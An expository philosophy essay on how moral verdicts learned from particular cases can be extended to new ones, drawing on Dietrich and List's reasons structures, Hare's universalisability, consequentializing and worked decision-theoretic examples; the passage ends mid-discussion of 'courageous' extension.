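# Extending learned moral judgments to new cases: when a theory licenses it

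## The problem of carrying moral verdicts over to new cases

People learn much of what they know about right and wrong from particular situations, and then have to act in others. A trainee nurse learns from her seniors to tell a patient his diagnosis when he asks, not to tell his employer, and not to tell his wife unless he agrees. One evening, while the patient is unconscious, his brother phones to ask for the diagnosis. The illness runs in families, so the brother may have it too. The nurse's lessons did not cover this case. The brother is an outsider, like the employer, but his own health is at stake, as the patient's was. What, if anything, entitles her to a verdict about him?

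The question belongs to moral philosophy, but some of the most precise work on it uses tools from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

### Options, contexts and properties

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List, whose *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) starts from situations of choice. An *option* is an act the agent could choose, such as telling the brother or refusing him. A *context* is a situation of choice, made up of the options on offer and the surrounding circumstances, such as the patient being unconscious. A *verdict* is a judgment about which options in a context are permissible.

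The verdicts for all contexts together form a *rightness function*, which assigns to each context its set of permissible options. It does not include the reasons they are permissible. If [K] is the set of options available in context K, then R(K) is the set of permissible options in [K]. R(K) can contain all the available options, only one, or none, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma.

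The nurse has only part of such a function. Her *learned domain* is the set of contexts for which she already has verdicts, and her *target domain* is the set of all contexts for which she wants them. Her problem is how to extend her verdicts from the smaller domain to the larger one.

A moral verdict can carry over to a new case only if the same option can appear in more than one context. Dietrich and List therefore advise leaving circumstances out of the description of an option. "Telling the brother" is then the same act whether the patient is awake or unconscious, and one can ask whether it would still be permissible if the patient were awake. If "telling the brother while the patient lies unconscious on a Tuesday" were a separate option, nothing the nurse knew about telling him on a Monday would apply to it.

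New options turn up as well as new circumstances, and this is where properties come in. As Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, an option that nobody has met before may still be a new combination of familiar features. A *property*, in their sense, is a feature that an option has in a context, and it can be of three kinds:

- An option property depends on the option alone. "Reveals a secret" is one: telling the brother has it in any circumstances in which the diagnosis is secret from him, and the description of the act can include that much.
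- A context property depends on the context alone. "The patient cannot be asked" holds or fails whatever the nurse goes on to do.
- A relational property depends on both. "Gives away less than any other way of warning the brother" may be true of advising him to see his doctor when the only alternative is to tell him everything, and false when the nurse could also send him a general leaflet about family illnesses. Politeness is Dietrich and List's own example, since the same act can be polite in one setting and rude in another.

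A theory's *admissible properties* are those it is allowed to treat as possible moral reasons. Not every property is a serious candidate; nobody thinks the nurse's duty depends on whether the brother's surname has an odd number of letters. The choice of admissible properties matters because, as Dietrich and List show, without any limit "being this option in this context" becomes admissible. A theory can then fit any verdicts by citing, for each case, the fact that it is that case. Such a theory explains nothing and gives no help with new cases.

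### What it means to license a verdict

Three questions about the nurse's call are easy to confuse: whether what she has learned determines a verdict, whether that verdict is correct, and whether she is justified in relying on it.

The rule "tell nobody without the patient's consent" fits everything the nurse's seniors taught her, and it implies that she should refuse the brother. But the rule "tell those who have the patient's consent or whose own health is at stake" fits her lessons just as well and implies the opposite. So a rule can give a definite verdict on a new case, and that verdict can still be wrong. The nurse might also get the right answer by tossing a coin, but she would not be justified in acting on it. Even a careful person whose judgment is justified by good evidence is sometimes wrong.

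Something *licenses* a new verdict if it justifies the agent in relying on that verdict. Whether the agent is justified depends on the other two questions, because the agent has no verdict to rely on unless their material determines one, and grounds for relying on a verdict are grounds for thinking it correct. A proof that a rule yields an answer in every possible context therefore provides only part of the justification, since the agent also needs grounds for thinking those answers correct.

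### Cases alike in every relevant respect

Few people dispute that two cases alike in every relevant respect should get the same verdict, so a verdict on one can be extended to the other. Moral philosophers have defended this principle under two names.

*Universalisability* is the claim that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case is committed to making the same judgment about every relevantly similar case. The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the doctrine its best-known modern form, and Sukristiono (2025) reconstructs his argument in *Debunking Moral Generalism*. Someone who calls one thing red but denies that a relevantly similar thing is red misuses the word "red". Moral words also follow rules of use, so "this act is right" entails "any relevantly similar act is right". This in turn entails that the act has some property, or set of properties, and that everything with it is right.

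How much this implies depends on what "like" means. Sukristiono imagines a person with first-aid training who is late for a meeting, sees an accident and stops to help. If helping was right, it was also right for an exact double in an exactly similar street, and for another passer-by with the same training and the same sort of meeting to get to, but different coloured shoelaces. Sukristiono regards both extensions as true by the meaning of the words, and thinks that even the sternest critics of moral principles should accept them. Dispute begins when someone picks out one property, such as producing the most benefit, and extends the verdict to every act that shares it.

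This is also called *supervenience*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines one set of properties as supervening on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. In ethics, this means that two acts cannot differ only in whether they are right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in the sum, the method, the trust that customers placed in the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed.

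Most philosophers find some version of this thesis obvious, and many assert it with little argument. The entry offers a reason from the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick. People accept that some things in the physical world just happen to be so, but about right and wrong, Sidgwick wrote, "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". Philosophers mostly dispute the exact form of the thesis, namely whether moral facts supervene on natural facts or on some wider class, and whether the connection holds because of the meaning of moral words or for some other reason. The version closest to the nurse's position concerns judgments instead of facts. On this version, anyone who takes two situations to be identical in all other respects, but judges them differently, makes a mistake.

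Supervenience also applies to cases that have not occurred. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, uses Hare's example that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone exactly like him in all other ways would also have been good, whether or not such a person ever lived. An agent who has to judge situations that have not yet come up needs a principle that covers them.

In practice the principle gives the nurse almost no help. Two situations are never exactly alike, and the brother's call certainly differs from anything in her lessons. She has to know which differences count, and neither doctrine specifies which. Väyrynen is explicit that supervenience requires only that some other difference underlie any moral difference, and that it leaves open which features matter. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, likewise presented universalisability as a thesis of logic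 from which nothing substantially moral follows.

Hare's example of a debtor, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, shows the limits of using universalisability to extend moral verdicts. A man can legally have his debtor imprisoned, but he also owes money to a third person. If he says he ought to imprison his debtor, he commits himself to the principle that creditors should do this when it is the only way to recover a debt. By that principle, his own creditor should imprison him. Universalisability rules out the reply "but this is *me*", because a mere difference of identity is never relevant, but it does not stop him from replying that his debtor drinks and he does not. To exclude such contrived distinctions, Hare needed a further argument about what the man could sincerely want for someone in each position, including the debtor's.

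The same gap can also permit racism, which is much worse. The philosopher Harry Gensler imagined a racist who wants to treat black people badly because they are "inferior", by which he means that they have low IQs, and observed that consistency would oblige him to treat some white people badly too. Sukristiono replies that a real racist's reason is the colour itself. Someone who counts race as a relevant respect can treat like cases alike and still discriminate without violating universalisability.

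Supervenience implies that whatever matches a particular wrongful embezzlement in every detail is also wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), neither defenders nor opponents of moral principles count such statements as principles. The statements are full of irrelevant detail and do not explain why the act is wrong. They also do not help an agent judge a new case, because a new case never matches the full description.

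### Nine acts and three verdicts

A small artificial example makes it possible to count the cases that a set of verdicts extends to. An agent may have to choose among nine acts of three types. An act of type A saves a life and keeps every promise. An act of type B saves a life by breaking a promise. An act of type C saves no one and keeps every promise. Each type has two daytime acts and one night-time act.

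| Type | Daytime acts | Night-time act | Saves a life | Breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a, a′ | aₙ | yes | no |
| B | b, b′ | bₙ | yes | yes |
| C | c, c′ | cₙ | no | no |

A menu is any non-empty set of these nine acts, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible menus. Each menu can come up in ordinary times or in an emergency, so the target domain contains 511 × 2 = 1,022 contexts. The admissible properties are three option properties ("saves a life", "breaks a promise" and "at night") and one context property ("in an emergency"). The example has no relational properties.

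The agent has learned three verdicts, all of them in ordinary times and each about a choice between two daytime acts:

- With a and b on offer, only a is permissible.
- With b and c on offer, only b is permissible.
- With a and c on offer, only a is permissible.

That leaves 1,019 contexts without a verdict. Universalisability provides verdicts for nine of them. The acts a and a′ have exactly the same admissible properties, as do b and b′, and c and c′, so the agent may substitute one for the other in each pair. Each of the three original choices then has four versions, which makes twelve contexts, including the original three. Even this small extension depends on the list of admissible properties. Suppose that a saves a stranger and a′ saves the agent's sister. If kinship were on the list, the two acts would no longer match.

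Extending the verdicts further depends on which properties are relevant. If the agent knew that the hour made no difference, night-time acts could stand in for daytime ones, each choice would come in nine versions, and the three verdicts would cover 27 contexts. If emergencies made no difference either, they would cover 54. But an emergency might cancel ordinary promises, or a rescue at night might endanger the rescuers. The agent cannot tell from the three verdicts, because they all concern daytime acts in ordinary times. Swapping one act for another also never produces a verdict on a larger menu, such as a, b and c together.

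There are four competing views of how an agent can extend learned moral verdicts to new cases. The simplest holds that the agent needs only the verdicts themselves, or at most a ranking of the options from better to worse. Dietrich and List appeal to a theory of the reasons behind the verdicts, which specifies which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh others. On a third view, rooted in legal practice, the agent compares the new case with decided ones and argues from the similarities and differences. Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, hold that trained judgment can recognise what matters in a new case without any theory.

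## The view that verdicts or a ranking of options are enough

The nurse could do the right thing about the brother's call without knowing why it was right. Some philosophers similarly think that moral theories are meant to guide action, so if two theories permit exactly the same acts in every situation, it matters little which one we choose. On this view, a complete list of verdicts would contain nearly everything of value in a theory. An agent who wants something shorter than a list can use a ranking of the options and choose the highest one available.

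### The case for leaving out the reasons

The philosopher Jamie Dreier defends a version of this view using a technique he calls *consequentializing*. Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many rival theories forbid certain acts, such as breaking a promise, even when the outcome would be better. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, Portmore (2007) explains how to turn such a theory into a consequentialist one by treating whatever it considers relevant to the rightness of acts as relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead.

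The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the theory that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one. Both theories forbid lying and murder, and differ only in what they say makes these acts wrong.

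One ranking for everybody is not always enough. Most people think that Abe should not break his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one. To reproduce this verdict, consequentializers give each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranking puts his own broken promise below the other two, but Bert's does not. Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, adds that the rankings may have to vary with time, since many theories forbid Abe to break a promise today even to keep himself from breaking two next week.

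Dreier thinks that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are only "notational variants", like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. According to Baumann, this view rests on the claim that people's idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from their idea of what to choose. If so, calling one outcome better than another adds nothing to the verdict that one should bring about the first. Dietrich and List compare this position with instrumentalism about science, the view that the main point of a scientific theory is to accommodate the observations.

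Rankings also have practical advantages. In the example of the nine acts, a single ordering of all nine would give a verdict on each of the 511 menus. Decision theory works with rankings of outcomes, so the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory to find out what it implies when the agent does not know how things will turn out.

Portmore's main objection to Dreier is that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right", so two theories can agree on every verdict and still be rivals. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this might matter in practice. One person thinks acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills whatever produces the most happiness. Another thinks acts are right because they produce the most happiness. They agree about what to do. But if the first person became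 convinced that God was cruel and willed torture, she, unlike the second, would have to conclude that torture was right.

A more basic problem with applying Dreier's argument to the nurse is that Dreier compares complete theories, which already give a verdict on every possible act, and she has only part of one. The two rules that fit her lessons, one of which makes an exception for people whose own health is at stake, give different verdicts about the brother. They are therefore not notational variants, and she has to choose between them.

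She also cannot get the missing verdict from a ranking she builds by consequentializing. The most direct method ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. To use it, she must already know which acts are permissible. Brown (2011) makes this dependence explicit in *Consequentialize This*. To give consequentializers the best possible chance, he lets them define "the good" as whatever one ought to maximise. On that definition, nobody can first find out what is good and then work out what is right.

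Portmore prefers a less mechanical method. He starts from judgments about which outcomes an agent ought to prefer, compares them with judgments about which acts are right, and revises both until they fit together. A mother might think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she does not, and she would have to give up one of these judgments. A ranking reached this way is based on more than verdicts, so it could in principle support a new verdict. But the support would come from a fresh judgment about which outcome to prefer in the new case. The nurse would have to judge whether she ought to prefer that the brother knows, because she could not work that out from her old ranking.

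### When a ranking fits the verdicts

Dietrich and List's definition makes it possible to test whether a ranking captures a set of verdicts. Write x ≽ y for "x ranks at least as high as y". A ranking *represents* a rightness function R if, in every context K,

R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}.

In words, the permissible options in a context are exactly those that rank at least as high as every option on offer.

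A ranking is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. The definition does not require this, although people who read x ≽ y as "x is at least as good as y" normally expect it. Without transitivity, a ranking can represent some moral dilemmas. If x ranks strictly above y, y above z, and z above x, then each option has another above it, so none is permissible. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested consequentializing theories with dilemmas in this way. Brown thinks that such theories cannot be consequentialized, because a ranking of outcomes as better or worse cannot be circular.

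Some sets of verdicts do not fit any ranking, transitive or not. Dietrich and List adapt a condition from Marcel Richter's work on rational choice to identify the sets that do fit one. The condition applies to any option x available in any context. If, for each option y available in that context, there is some context, the same or another, in which x is permissible and y is available, then x must be permissible in the original context. A ranking can represent a rightness function if and only if the function meets this condition.

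If x is permissible while y is available, any ranking that fits the verdicts must place x at least as high as y. So when the verdicts place x at least as high as everything available in a context, the ranking makes x permissible there, and the rightness function must do so too. Conversely, we can construct a ranking by placing x at least as high as y whenever x is permissible in some context where y is available. Richter's condition guarantees that this ranking reproduces the original verdicts.

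The condition rules out some patterns of choice. Dietrich and List imagine someone who chooses the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but chooses the banana when only the apple and the banana are on offer. No ranking fits both choices. They regard this as a merit of ranking theories, because the hypothesis that someone follows a ranking can turn out to be false.

### Cake and consent

Good manners can also violate Richter's condition. In an example Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen, it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. When a big, a medium and a small piece are on the plate, a guest may take the medium or the small one. When only the medium and the small piece are left, the medium one is the biggest, so only the small one is permissible.

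No ranking fits these verdicts. With all three pieces on the plate, the medium and small pieces are both permissible, so they would have to tie. With only those two left, only the small piece is permissible, so it would have to rank strictly above the medium one. The verdicts therefore violate Richter's condition, which requires the medium piece to be permissible when only those two are left, because it was permissible on the full plate, where the small piece was also available.

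The nurse's own lessons do not fit a ranking either, so the problem remains even if someone objects that the cake example is about manners rather than morals. She may tell the patient's wife if the patient agrees, and must refuse if he does not. Here the options, telling the wife or refusing her, stay the same and only the circumstances change. If he agrees, telling is permissible, so it must rank at least as high as refusing. If he does not, only refusing is permissible, so it must rank strictly above telling. No single ranking of the two acts can meet both requirements.

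Dreier claims only that every *plausible* theory has a consequentialist counterpart, so he can set aside examples he finds implausible, as he does with theories that allow moral dilemmas. Dietrich and List doubt that he can dismiss all the awkward examples this way, including the theory of politeness. A rule about a patient's consent would be even harder to dismiss. Hurley argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories resist consequentializing, because the ranking leaves out features that these theories use to assess acts.

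### Redescribing the options

The natural repair is to describe each option in more detail. If "telling the wife with her husband's consent" and "telling the wife without it" are different acts, the first can rank above refusal and the second below it.

Describing options finely enough always produces a ranking that fits the verdicts. Dietrich and List replace each option x with the pair "x in context K". Within each context, they rank the permissible pairs equally and above the impermissible ones. Each pair occurs in only one context, so no two verdicts can conflict, and every rightness function has such a ranking, however strange its verdicts are.

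A pair that occurs in only one context cannot occur in a new one, so the redescribed ranking only restates the list of verdicts and gives no guidance on cases outside it.

A sensible defender would stop well short of the limit and add only as much context as the verdicts require. Dietrich and List discuss a proposal of this kind by Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu. If a guest will not take the last apple, we can distinguish the option "an apple when there are others" from the option "the last apple". Both options can recur at any number of parties, so a guest who ranks the last apple low will know what to do at the next party.

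This is a good solution, but it depends on a decision about which properties matter, and the ranking does not contain that decision. Whoever builds the richer options has to include the number of apples in the description and leave out the colour of the tablecloth. The nurse has to include consent when she describes telling the wife, and leave out the day of the week. If she leaves out too much, no ranking fits her verdicts, and if she includes everything, the ranking fits but never applies to another case.

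### How far a ranking reaches

S. A. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks that whether a theory can be consequentialized matters less than whether it should be. For an agent who has to judge new cases, whether it should be depends on how many of those cases the resulting ranking would cover.

Dietrich and List find that a ranking of options supports only two kinds of prediction, and their point applies to moral verdicts as well as choices. First, the agent can repeat an old verdict when the same context recurs, though a plain list of verdicts would work just as well for that. Second, the agent can judge a new context if the ranking already includes every option in it. The ranking provides no way to place an option that the agent has never encountered.

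The example of the nine acts shows how little this amounts to. The ranking that fits the agent's three verdicts puts a above b and b above c. Three acts form seven possible menus, and each menu can come up in ordinary times or in an emergency, so the ranking covers at most 14 of the 1,022 contexts in the target domain. They break down as follows:

| Contexts covered by the ranking of a, b and c | Number |
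|---|---|
| The three learned contexts | 3 |
| A single act on offer, in ordinary times or in an emergency | 6 |
| All three acts on offer in ordinary times | 1 |
| Two or three acts on offer in an emergency | 4 |

The three learned contexts need no ranking. In the six contexts with only one act, the ranking makes that act permissible merely because it ranks at least as high as itself. Some people would dispute that the act is always permissible, because they think murder would be wrong even if it were the only option.

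Applying the ranking to the four emergency contexts assumes that it stays the same in an emergency, and none of the learned verdicts supports that assumption.

The only remaining new context in ordinary times that offers a real choice is the menu of a, b and c together. According to the ranking, only act a is permissible there. This verdict is reasonable, but it too goes beyond what the agent has learned. It depends on the assumption that adding a third act does not change how the other two compare, and that assumption would be wrong in the example of the guest and the cake.

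Transitivity adds nothing in this example. If the agent had learned only the verdicts on a and b and on b and c, transitivity would have supplied the comparison between a and c. But transitivity cannot rank an act that the agent has never compared with anything. The act a′ has the same admissible properties as a, yet a ranking of a, b and c does not include it or the other five acts. In 1,008 of the 1,022 contexts, at least one act on offer is unranked.

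### Rankings of structured options

A defender could fairly object that this count treats a ranking as a bare list of names, which useful rankings rarely are. Utilitarians, for example, rank options by the total welfare they produce, so a new option that yields 12 units of welfare goes between one that yields 15 and one that yields 10.

Dietrich and List cite similar work in economics by Lancaster and by Gorman, in which a consumer's preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics. A tenant who knows how much extra rent she would pay for another room or a shorter journey to work can rank a flat on the day it comes on the market.

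Lazar's use of decision theory suggests another kind of extension. Suppose an agent values the outcomes of options a, b and c at 10, 6 and 0. A new option offers an even chance of a's outcome or c's. Its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 5. The agent should therefore prefer b to the new option, although no earlier verdict was about a gamble.

All three rankings extend to new options, but the order of the old options does not determine where a new one belongs. To place it, someone needs to know a property of the new option and how that property bears on the ranking. A utilitarian who knew that the first option ranked above the second, but not how much welfare either produced, could not place an option that yields 12 units. Even if he knew all the totals, he could not place it without knowing that the ranking was based on welfare, because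 the first option might have ranked higher for some other reason, such as keeping a promise.

Evaluating the gamble requires extra information in the same way. If b had a value of 4 instead of 6, the order of a, b and c would be the same, but the gamble would be better than b. The agent's three verdicts are compatible with both values. Decision theory can extend the ranking only once we know how far apart the options are in value, and verdicts about simple choices do not provide that information.

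Dietrich and List accordingly treat utilitarianism as a theory of reasons, on which total welfare is what matters in every context and more of it outweighs less. The defender can accept this and keep part of the original view. If the same properties matter in every context, and all of them belong to the options alone, then an agent needs no theory beyond a ranking of combinations of properties. Whether we call that a ranking or a theory of reasons makes little difference. The examples of the cake and the patient's consent do not meet these conditions.

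Even where the conditions hold, the agent needs grounds for its choice of properties. In the nine-act example, the agent could rank the types instead of the acts, A above B above C, and would then have a verdict in all 1,022 contexts. But the agent would also have to assume that neither the hour nor an emergency ever makes a difference, which the three verdicts cannot show.

### Taking verdicts on someone's word

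Philosophers who study moral knowledge have found a similar limit in people who accept moral verdicts from others. Alison Hills argues that someone who believes on another person's word that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. On her account, people who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the verdict from the reasons and, given the verdict, name the reasons, and they can do both in similar cases where the reasons and verdict are slightly different.

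The nurse needs to be able to judge similar cases. Suppose a senior colleague had told her only that she must not give the diagnosis to the patient's employer. If the colleague is reliable, the nurse may well know this. But when the patient's landlord phones, she has no reasons from which to work out whether she may tell him.

Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, helps explain the difference by distinguishing evidence that something is so from the reason why it is so. Paw prints and an overturned garbage can are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they are not why it is there. If telling a story would hurt Jones's feelings, however, that is why it would be wrong to tell it. The colleague's word is more like the paw prints, because it gives the nurse grounds for believing that telling the employer is wrong without showing her what makes it wrong. Hurt feelings may also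 count against telling many other stories, but the colleague's word supports a verdict only on the acts she was talking about.

Makin thinks that the colleague would not solve the problem by adding a reason, such as "because that would betray his confidence". On his account, moral knowledge partly consists in knowing how to apply moral concepts, and testimony cannot pass on that skill even when it includes the grounds for the verdict. The nurse would still have to recognise a betrayal of confidence when she met one. Makin makes a parallel objection to moral theories, which he considers no better able to deliver moral knowledge, so his argument does not support replacing a list of verdicts with a theory of reasons.

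Paulina Sliwa argues, against Hills, that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. She also thinks Hills defines moral understanding too narrowly by tying it to giving and following explanations and drawing conclusions. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and first-hand experience can be important in acquiring it.

Sliwa's defence of testimony is plausible in the employer's case, since it is normal for a trainee to trust an experienced colleague on such a point. But that trust justifies only a verdict the nurse already has. If she also has the ability Sliwa describes, she can judge the landlord's call, but she then has more than a set of verdicts, even if she cannot put the rest into words.

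She could phone her colleague and ask about the brother. That may be the most sensible option, and it could give her a justified verdict. But it would add only one context to her learned domain, so if a cousin phoned an hour later, she would have to ask again.

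## The view that a theory of reasons extends the verdicts

The nurse's colleague could have spared her the later phone calls by telling her what mattered as well as what to do. Suppose the colleague had said that what matters is whether an act betrays the patient's confidence, and that any act that does is worse than any act that does not. This theory is very small, but it covers the landlord and the cousin as well as the employer, provided the nurse can recognise a betrayal of confidence.

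Dietrich and List give theories of this kind an exact form, which fits a very large class of moral theories.

### Reasons structures

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by a *reasons structure*, which has two parts:

- The *normative relevance function* N assigns to each context K a set N(K), which contains the properties that matter in that context.
- The *weighing relation* ⊵ compares sets of properties. "S ⊵ T" means that S weakly outweighs T: it either outweighs T or ties with it.

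To find the permissible options in K, start with P(x, K), the set of all admissible properties that option x has in that context. Then discard the properties that do not matter there. What remains is the set of x's relevant properties:

N(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ N(K).

An option is permissible if its relevant properties weakly outweigh those of every option on offer:

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}.

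This formula has the same form as the one for a ranking, but it compares sets of relevant properties instead of options.

Two theories can treat the same properties as relevant but weigh them differently. Suppose that the only relevant properties, in every context, are violations of particular rights. On one theory, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one. On a stricter theory, only the empty set, meaning no violations, outweighs any other set. If every available option violates some right, the utilitarianism of rights permits the option with the fewest violations, while the stricter theory permits none of them.

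Dietrich and List place one constraint on N. Write P(K) for the set of context properties of K. Then

if P(K) = P(K′), then N(K) = N(K′).

Contexts with the same context properties must make the same properties relevant. This constraint allows the nurse to think that confidentiality matters less when a life is in danger, but not that it matters less on Tuesday's shift than on Monday's, unless she can point to a difference between the two situations that is on her list of admissible properties. The constraint resembles supervenience, applied to what matters instead of to what is right.

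They place no constraint on the weighing relation. It can be circular, and it can leave some sets of properties uncompared. Because it compares whole sets, it also need not add up fixed weights. For example, breaking a promise might count heavily against an act in one combination of properties and hardly at all in another.

### Choices that no ranking fits

A theory of reasons can handle the cake example, which no ranking could fit, if the relevant property is being the biggest piece on offer. This property is relational, and the medium piece has it on one plate but not on the other. The rule about the patient's wife works in the same way if the only relevant property is betraying a confidence. When the patient consents, neither telling his wife nor refusing betrays a confidence, so the two acts tie and both are permissible. Without his consent, telling her betrays a confidence and refusing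 does not, so the nurse must refuse.

A slightly richer example of politeness shows how old verdicts can reach new options. Dietrich and List describe a dinner guest, Polite Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Four properties matter to her in every context: being big, being medium, being small, and being polite to take, which means not being the last of its kind. Her weighing relation puts the possible combinations in this order:

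{big, polite} ▷ {medium, polite} ▷ {small, polite} ▷ {big} ▷ {medium} ▷ {small},

where ▷ means "strictly outweighs". Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because {small, polite} outweighs {big}.

Suppose Pauline is now offered two small guavas and one big mango, and has never seen either fruit. A ranking of apples and bananas doesn't cover guavas or mangoes. But the guavas are small and polite to take, and the mango is big and the last of its kind. In every respect that matters to Pauline, this choice is the same as the one between the apples and the banana, so she should take a guava.

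Dietrich and List also discuss a case about morality rather than manners, which they take from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, inspired by the work of Larry Temkin. An agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight one. Dietrich and List stipulate that these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare, respectively. They grant three intuitions about choices between two of the options. The agent should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, because that produces more welfare. But the agent should cure the one rather than help the billions, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare other people something so slight.

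A ranking can fit these verdicts only if it is cyclic, and it would then permit none of the three options when all are available. The reasons structure avoids the cycle by adding a relational property to total welfare. An option is disrespectful if, compared with some available alternative, it would impose a far larger loss on somebody than the alternative would impose on anyone. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the cure is also available. Any option that is not disrespectful outweighs any option that is, and otherwise the option with more total welfare outweighs the one with less.

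All three verdicts follow, and so does a fourth, for the case where all three options are available. In that case, helping the billions is disrespectful, and of the other two options, helping the 10,000 produces more welfare, so the agent should help the 10,000. One can dispute this verdict, but it covers a choice that the three intuitions did not.

### Which verdicts have a reasons structure

Some sets of verdicts do not fit any reasons structure. Dietrich and List prove that a rightness function has a reasons structure if and only if it meets the following condition for every option x in every context K: x is permissible in K if, for each option y available in K, there is some context in which an option with exactly x's properties is permissible while an option with exactly y's properties is available. This is Richter's condition, with sets of properties in place of options.

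Every reasons structure meets the condition. "Exactly x's properties" includes the properties of the context, so the other context must have the same context properties as K. By the constraint on N, the same properties therefore matter in both. If x's relevant properties weakly outweigh y's in the other context, they also do so in K, and if this holds for every y, then x is permissible in K.

For the converse, one can build a structure from the verdicts. In this structure, every admissible property is relevant in every context, and one set of properties weakly outweighs another whenever an option with the first set is permissible in some context where an option with the second is available. The condition guarantees that this structure reproduces the original verdicts.

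The condition rules out some combinations of verdicts. In the example of the nine acts, no reasons structure permits a but forbids a′ when both are available, because the two acts have the same admissible properties. Admitting more properties makes the condition easier to meet, and admitting sufficiently artificial ones makes it trivial.

The more worrying problem is that a structure that fits the learned verdicts may give little help in judging new cases. The structure in the proof treats everything on the list as a reason. An agent who adopted it after learning a few verdicts about daytime cases would have no verdict about cases at night, even if the time of day made no difference. To extend the verdicts very far, the agent needs a structure that omits some admissible properties, and omitting a property is a substantive claim that it does not matter.

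### Cautious, semi-courageous and courageous extensions

In their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List represent theories that already give a verdict in every context. The methods for reaching new contexts come from their 2016 paper, in which they try to predict a person's choices from those already observed. They call these three methods "choice predictors". Applying them to morality requires replacing "chosen" with "permissible".

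Each method starts from a reasons structure that fits the learned verdicts. It then extends N to new contexts without changing the weighing relation. The methods differ in how much a new context must have in common with the learned ones.

The nine acts make it possible to count what each method adds. The agent has learned that, in ordinary times and in the daytime, a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The acts a and b differ only in that b breaks a promise, and the agent's verdict treats them differently, so breaking a promise must matter. The acts a and c differ only in that a saves a life, so saving a life must matter too. Nothing in the verdicts requires the hour to matter. The simplest structure therefore makes two properties relevant in all three learned contexts, and its weighing relation is

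{saves a life} ▷ {saves a life, breaks a promise} ▷ ∅,

with {saves a life} also outweighing the empty set ∅. These are the relevant properties of acts of type A, B and C respectively. Assume as well that each set ties with itself.

**Cautious extension.** A new context must offer the same full sets of properties as some learned context. Even properties that do not matter must match, so night-time acts and emergencies are excluded. The verdict on a and b extends to any menu that contains at least one daytime act of type A, at least one of type B, and nothing else. There are 2² − 1 = 3 ways to pick one or both of the daytime acts of a given type, so each of the three learned verdicts covers 3 × 3 = 9 contexts. The total is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, including the three learned contexts.

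Universalisability gave only twelve contexts when the agent swapped one act for another. The other fifteen menus contain a duplicate, such as a, a′ and b together. A duplicate can change the verdict. For example, adding a second banana to the basket makes it polite for Pauline to take one. But it also changes the banana's properties, so the cautious extension would not treat the two baskets as the same.

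**Semi-courageous extension** requires a new context to match learned contexts in two ways. It must have the same context properties as some learned context, which determines which properties are relevant. Its options must also have the same sets of relevant properties as those in some learned context, which determines the verdict. The two learned contexts can be different.

Emergencies are still excluded, because the agent has learned no verdicts in one, but night-time acts are now included, because the hour is not a relevant property. With three acts of each type, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 ways to pick at least one of a given type, so each learned verdict covers 7 × 7 = 49 contexts. The total is 3 × 49 = 147 contexts, again including the three learned ones.

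**Courageous extension** relaxes the requirement about context properties so that only the *causally relevant* ones have to match, meaning those that change which properties matter. Dietrich and List test a context property for causal relevance by comparing a context that has it with one that lacks it but differs as little as possible in its other context properties. The property is causally relevant if different properties matter in the two contexts.

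In the agent's structure, the same two properties matter in every learned context, so no context property is causally relevant. The courageous extension therefore applies the verdicts to emergencies too, doubling the count to 2 × 147 = 294. But the constraint on N makes the same properties matter in all ordinary contexts, so the three verdicts could not have shown a difference in emergencies.

A fourth verdict could change this. Suppose the agent learns that when a, b and c are available in an emergency, a and b are permissible but c is not. Breaking a promise cannot matter there, because if it did, b would be impermissible, as before. Saving a life still matters, because c is impermissible. The simplest structure now drops breaking a promise from the relevant properties in emergencies, and "in an emergency" becomes causally relevant.

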